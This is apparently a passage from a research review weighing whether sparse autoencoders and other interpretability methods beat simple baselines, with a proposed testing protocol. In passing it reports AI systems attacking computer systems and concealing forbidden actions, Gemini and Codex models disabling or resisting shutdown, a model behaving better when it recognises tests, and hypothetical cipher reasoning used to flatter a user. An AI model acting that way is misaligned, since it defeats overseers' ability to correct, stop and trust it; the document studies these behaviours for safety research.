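In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that SAEs may be solving a problem that mostly does not exist. He returns to the evidence that first convinced many researchers of superposition, the usual reason for training SAEs. He helped produce some of that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read, but Cammarata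 now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

He also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that grow into related areas during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" without that history.

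For language models, he gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. He warns that the new percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

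In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more detailed tests on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on a few strong ones. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

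In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the commenter testingthewaters (2026) replied that such results depend on the texts used. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so the commenter wanted to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The commenter also proposed a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. SAEs have struggled with a very similar test.

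If Cammarata is right, the case for training new dictionaries becomes much weaker, though existing ones would not become useless. Neurons come with the model, so an auditor has to produce descriptions of them but doesn't have to train anything. This is the situation in the fourth row of the table, where a new dictionary's small advantage over an alternative that needs no training has to justify all the work of making it.

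Goodfire's change of direction doesn't prove that it was disinterested, since a company can gain from promoting a new idea as well as from defending an old one. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. There is no evidence that these talks influenced the research, and claims about why other groups kept releasing SAEs require the same caution.

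Anthropic's interpretability team had probably been committed to dictionaries the longest, from Bricken and colleagues' early SAEs to crosscoders. Its main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey, who had helped introduce crosscoders, wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

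Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now requires. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey's concern about written reasoning also applies outside Anthropic, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team has therefore moved away from the broad aim that once justified large dictionaries, but it has not ruled out using them. Six months earlier, Der and colleagues had called SAEs valuable for finding the cause of a known behaviour, which is what these investigators needed to do.

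## What a repurposed method should have to show

Finding out whether a repurposed method is good at its new job requires comparing it with simple alternatives on the new task. Neither a large investment in the method nor a lab's decision to move on from it can show this. Marks makes the case for such comparisons in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, which summarises a talk from August 2024, before the main negative results on SAEs. He worries that a finding about a model's internals may be an illusion, or true but too unimportant to help anyone.

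Saliency maps illustrate the first worry. They supposedly highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on to classify it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights and got equally convincing pictures, so the maps may have done little more than detect edges. Marks expects such an illusion to break down when someone tries to use the method for a practical task. The task's goal also has to make sense without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit behind a behaviour does not, because only interpretability methods could compete.

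Even saliency maps may have a second use. Martin Wattenberg told Marks that some researchers had used the maps to discover that some of their images contained the written labels. Marks had not looked into the case. Someone browsing the images might have noticed the writing just as quickly, so this use also needs to be compared with browsing.

Marks asks for a fair fight, in which competing methods work under the same restrictions. SHIFT, his method for removing the gender shortcut from a profession classifier, used no labelled data on gender, so the competing methods couldn't either. In a "no holds barred" contest, researchers could collect such data for a competing method, and Marks is sure that SHIFT would lose. He thinks a fair fight is usually enough to show that an insight is real. But it doesn't show that anyone should use the method, unless the restrictions also apply in practice.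 Proponents who say that a new use makes up for an old failure therefore need to show that their method wins the "no holds barred" contest.

### How often a useless method wins

Suppose a method has no real advantage, and its defenders try it on several new tasks. On each task, it has a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one lucky win in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column of this table shows what happens if the defenders test every winner again on new data, with another 5% chance of luck:

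| Tasks tried | At least one lucky win | At least one lucky win that repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% |

Published results can mislead readers even if nobody hides anything. If 20 groups each try one use and only those that succeed write a paper, the published record looks the same as if one group had tried 20 uses and reported only its successes. Trying several layers, dictionary sizes or prompts on one task also makes a lucky success more likely.

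Defenders of a repurposed method should report how many uses they tried, including the ones that failed. If they tried 20, readers can ask for a result that luck would produce only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20). This keeps the chance of at least one lucky success across all 20 to about 5%.

In their paper on 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and their co-authors (2025) noted that the promising results in early research on SAEs each came from studying a single example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour, and that there were surprisingly few negative results. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they were at first excited by apparent SAE wins of their own on datasets with many wrong labels. Those wins came from comparing each method's best test scores. When the researchers used separate data to choose between methods, they could not reliably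 pick the better one, so the wins were probably luck.

A narrow lead on one dataset could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the HypotheSAEs result, which was more significant hypotheses than every rival on all three real datasets. A weak baseline is a bigger concern for that result, and reporting the number of attempts doesn't address it. The second uses that Kantamneni and colleagues tried looked promising until the team improved the baselines.

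### What a strong baseline shows

When a simple method matches an SAE, Marks concludes that the task was easier than it seemed, that interpretability as a whole is less necessary, or some of both. He concluded the same about the hidden-objectives audit.

How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the rival method. An ordinary linear probe revealed the same accidental punctuation cue as an SAE, but only after researchers examined what the probe responded to. Marks regards this as arguably another interpretability technique, so the result shifts some of the credit from SAEs to other ways of understanding a model. Semantic search is not an interpretability technique, so its success in the audit is mostly evidence against the need for interpretability. Marks also treats a probe as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier, because they don't need to understand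 the direction it has learned.

By this reasoning, DeepMind's result on harmful requests should lower confidence in SAEs and in interpretability generally. Conmy, who had worked on that study, replied to Marks that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and was now doing little work on it.

This makes it harder to answer a bad result by promising a better SAE. In AuditBench, the best tools used only inputs and outputs. A better SAE might close the gap, but its developers would also have to explain why auditors need to look inside the model at all. The same question arises when comparing what two models write, because a language model that read the responses did about as well as the SAE method.

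### Choosing the problem first

Google DeepMind's December 2025 strategy starts with the problem instead of the method. Researchers choose a "North Star", a meaningful goal on the way to making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task to measure progress towards it on today's models. They first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

The DeepMind team thinks its progress on SAEs in 2024 was slow partly because it lacked such tasks. The team had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but it was unclear how this affected what SAEs could do.

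In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using any white-box method. But Palisade, another group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

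Sometimes the simplest effective method is a white-box one. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single contrast pair of prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. DeepMind's team says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

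Repurposing usually starts with a tool and looks for a problem. Marks does this for interpretability as a whole in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. He calls it "a bit of an odd exercise" but thinks it is appropriate in this case. Starting with the problem instead prevents researchers from choosing a task because their method happened to win at it.

In the comments on DeepMind's strategy, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning for impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

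*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the story of the telescope. Spectacle makers combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo improved it and demonstrated it to the Venetian Senate by spotting ships 50 miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

This repurposing succeeded very well, but the spyglass had already worked at its first job. It also outperformed the naked eye, its baseline, as soon as Galileo saw the moons. Galileo also had questions guiding his observations. A reader pointed out to Bau that Galileo had long been working on the deepest scientific questions of his time, and Bau added context about the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

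DeepMind's team accepts that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected research and that some people should do it, but expects that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it. For most exploratory projects, the team suggests a limited period of exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a proxy task that researchers may choose after seeing what they have found. This is reasonable for exploration, but it brings back the selection problem, because researchers can pick a task on which their method is likely to succeed.

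### If models reveal less in their outputs

A proponent can accept these comparisons and argue that simple methods do well only because today's models are easy to read. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks imagines a chatbot that praises a user's joke after reasoning in a simple cipher that the joke is stale. Future models might reason in ways that are harder to decode, or keep secrets well enough that clever questions do not reveal them. Marks therefore wants ways of eliciting secrets that work just as well on more capable models.

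A commenter on DeepMind's strategy applied this argument to prefilling. The commenter thought prefilling works on current models partly because they aren't looking out for it, and suggested testing this now by making model organisms that know about the technique. Someone who was apparently one of the strategy's authors replied in support of narrow tests like this, but preferred real models that already show the problem.

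To support the argument, researchers would need to compare the methods on models whose outputs reveal less and less. If black-box methods get worse and SAEs do not, SAEs may become worth using even if they perform worse today.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test. They trained more than 720 models to make decisions by known rules. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations, and some gave no explanation. An agent then tried to predict each model's decisions on new examples. Every method used the same inputs, and the black-box baseline used only those inputs and the resulting decisions.

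When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, beat the black-box baseline. SAEs and the other white-box methods did not, although the researchers tried at least five SAE variants. Whether a piece of information mattered to the decision accounted for about 56% of the variation in one gradient method's signal, but less than 2.5% of the variation in the other white-box methods' signals. Zhong and colleagues think those methods mainly show what a model represents rather than what it uses to decide.

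This supports looking inside models that don't explain themselves truthfully, but not using SAEs to do it. The researchers had not adapted the SAEs to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. The decisive information also lined up neatly with particular tokens, so the gradient methods may do worse in a real audit. Zhong and colleagues trust their negative results more than their positive ones.

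### Time to mature

New methods can take years to become useful. Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability has already improved AI systems in several cases. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by tracing a network's decisions in a new way. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

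People could use the same argument to excuse any failure indefinitely, so its proponents should have to show progress on a fixed task. SAEs have had mixed results by this measure. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs were at best marginally better at classification, and the difference was not statistically significant. Newer designs also did not consistently improve performance on most tasks in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. But in Jørgensen and Hansen's study, better labels brought the performance of SAE steering much closer to that of LoRA, which suggests that some of the earlier failure was fixable. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones.

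Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on SAEs for GPT-4, argues for more patience in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still hopes to understand neural networks fully, and thinks that many pragmatic methods will eventually stop working because nobody knows why they work now. One way he proposes to measure progress is to replace a model's activations with simulations based on their explanations, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to start with easier ones.

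These measures could show that a method is becoming a better account of the model, but a claim that it is useful for a new job still needs a test on that job. In a comment on Marks's argument for practical tests, one reader wrote that information theory's elegance was the best predictor of its wide use. Marks replied that elegance is not a strong reason to expect an application if a framework has found none after a reasonable time. A proponent of an early method could make a similar prediction testable by naming a task, a target and a date. The date matters more when every new model needs another expensive dictionary.

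### Adding to a baseline without beating it

A method can also be valuable if it finds things the baseline misses. Smith and colleagues would have counted it in favour of SAEs if the SAEs had come close to the baseline's performance while differing from it non-trivially.

Suppose a black-box tool finds the hidden flaw in 60 of 100 models and an SAE finds it in 30. If those 30 are all among the 60, the SAE adds nothing. If 12 of them are new, the two tools together find 72. But running the black-box tool again with different prompts might find 15 more with the same effort. The useful comparison is therefore between the black-box tool plus the SAE and the black-box tool with an equal amount of extra effort.

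The comparison on 113 tasks let a practitioner choose an SAE classifier instead of a baseline, but did not combine the results of the two. A test of combined tools should also count the time an auditor loses to false leads, which were a serious problem for honesty steering in AuditBench.

### A protocol for testing a new use

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who claims that a method has found a new job:

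1. Choose the task and the measure of success before testing the method, and explain who needs the task done.
2. Build the strongest cheap rival, preferably with help from someone who expects the rival to win.
3. Give both methods the same inputs, computing budget and amount of human effort, and report any earlier training costs separately.
4. Use cases with known answers, including some in which the model hides the answer or gives a false one.
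5. Measure performance on held-out data that played no part in designing or choosing the methods.
6. Report every task and variant tried.

Suppose a team tests SAEs on 40 models with hidden flaws. The auditing agent gets the same result with the SAE as with the rival tool on 30 models, and on the other ten it finds the flaw with only one of the tools. If that tool is the SAE in six of the ten, the evidence is weak, because a fair coin would land heads at least six times out of ten about 38% of the time. Nine out of ten would be much better evidence, since the chance of at least nine heads is about 1%. But if the team tried 20 uses in this way, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 19%.

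The second step is important because researchers may not think of the best baseline. Kantamneni and Engels believed that only SAEs could find the accidental cues in their data until Nanda suggested checking ordinary probes against general text. Marks's standard is the best baseline that exists, even if the researcher hasn't heard of it. Nobody can be certain of meeting that standard, so the result should be treated as provisional in case someone finds a better baseline.

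Equal budgets are also hard to define. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for comparing a black-box tool that had a large budget with an SAE that could read only 50 fixed prompts. They give every method the same inputs, which makes the comparison fairer but prevents an auditor from choosing revealing prompts. They are considering a shared budget instead, but the result would depend partly on how well each method's prompts were chosen. Settings can be unfair too. A commenter on the work by Kantamneni and Engels argued that even a perfect SAE might lose if every task used the same layer, and proposed letting each method use several layers. A respondent doubted this would make a big difference but agreed it might favour the SAEs slightly.

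Tests with known answers usually require artificial models, which may be easier or harder to audit than real ones. For real models, researchers can test explanations by checking their predictions. DeepMind's team suggests finding a small change to the prompt that should stop a behaviour, then checking whether it does. Even a good proxy task can mislead if researchers optimise for it too heavily. For instance, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

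*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by baselines. It argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so the work that survives is whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it leads to understanding. This is a fair warning for a field that wants to understand models, but someone who answers a refutation by pointing to a new use has already appealed to usefulness. Barez, Haklay and colleagues would judge interpretability in general by its usefulness, specifically by whether its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

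Fixing the task in advance could also prevent discoveries. According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. In one of his projects, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They then asked whether strengthening that direction would make a model harder to jailbreak. The protocol would not restrict the exploration. It would apply to the claim about jailbreaks, requiring the team to choose a task before running the test and to use data it had not already explored.
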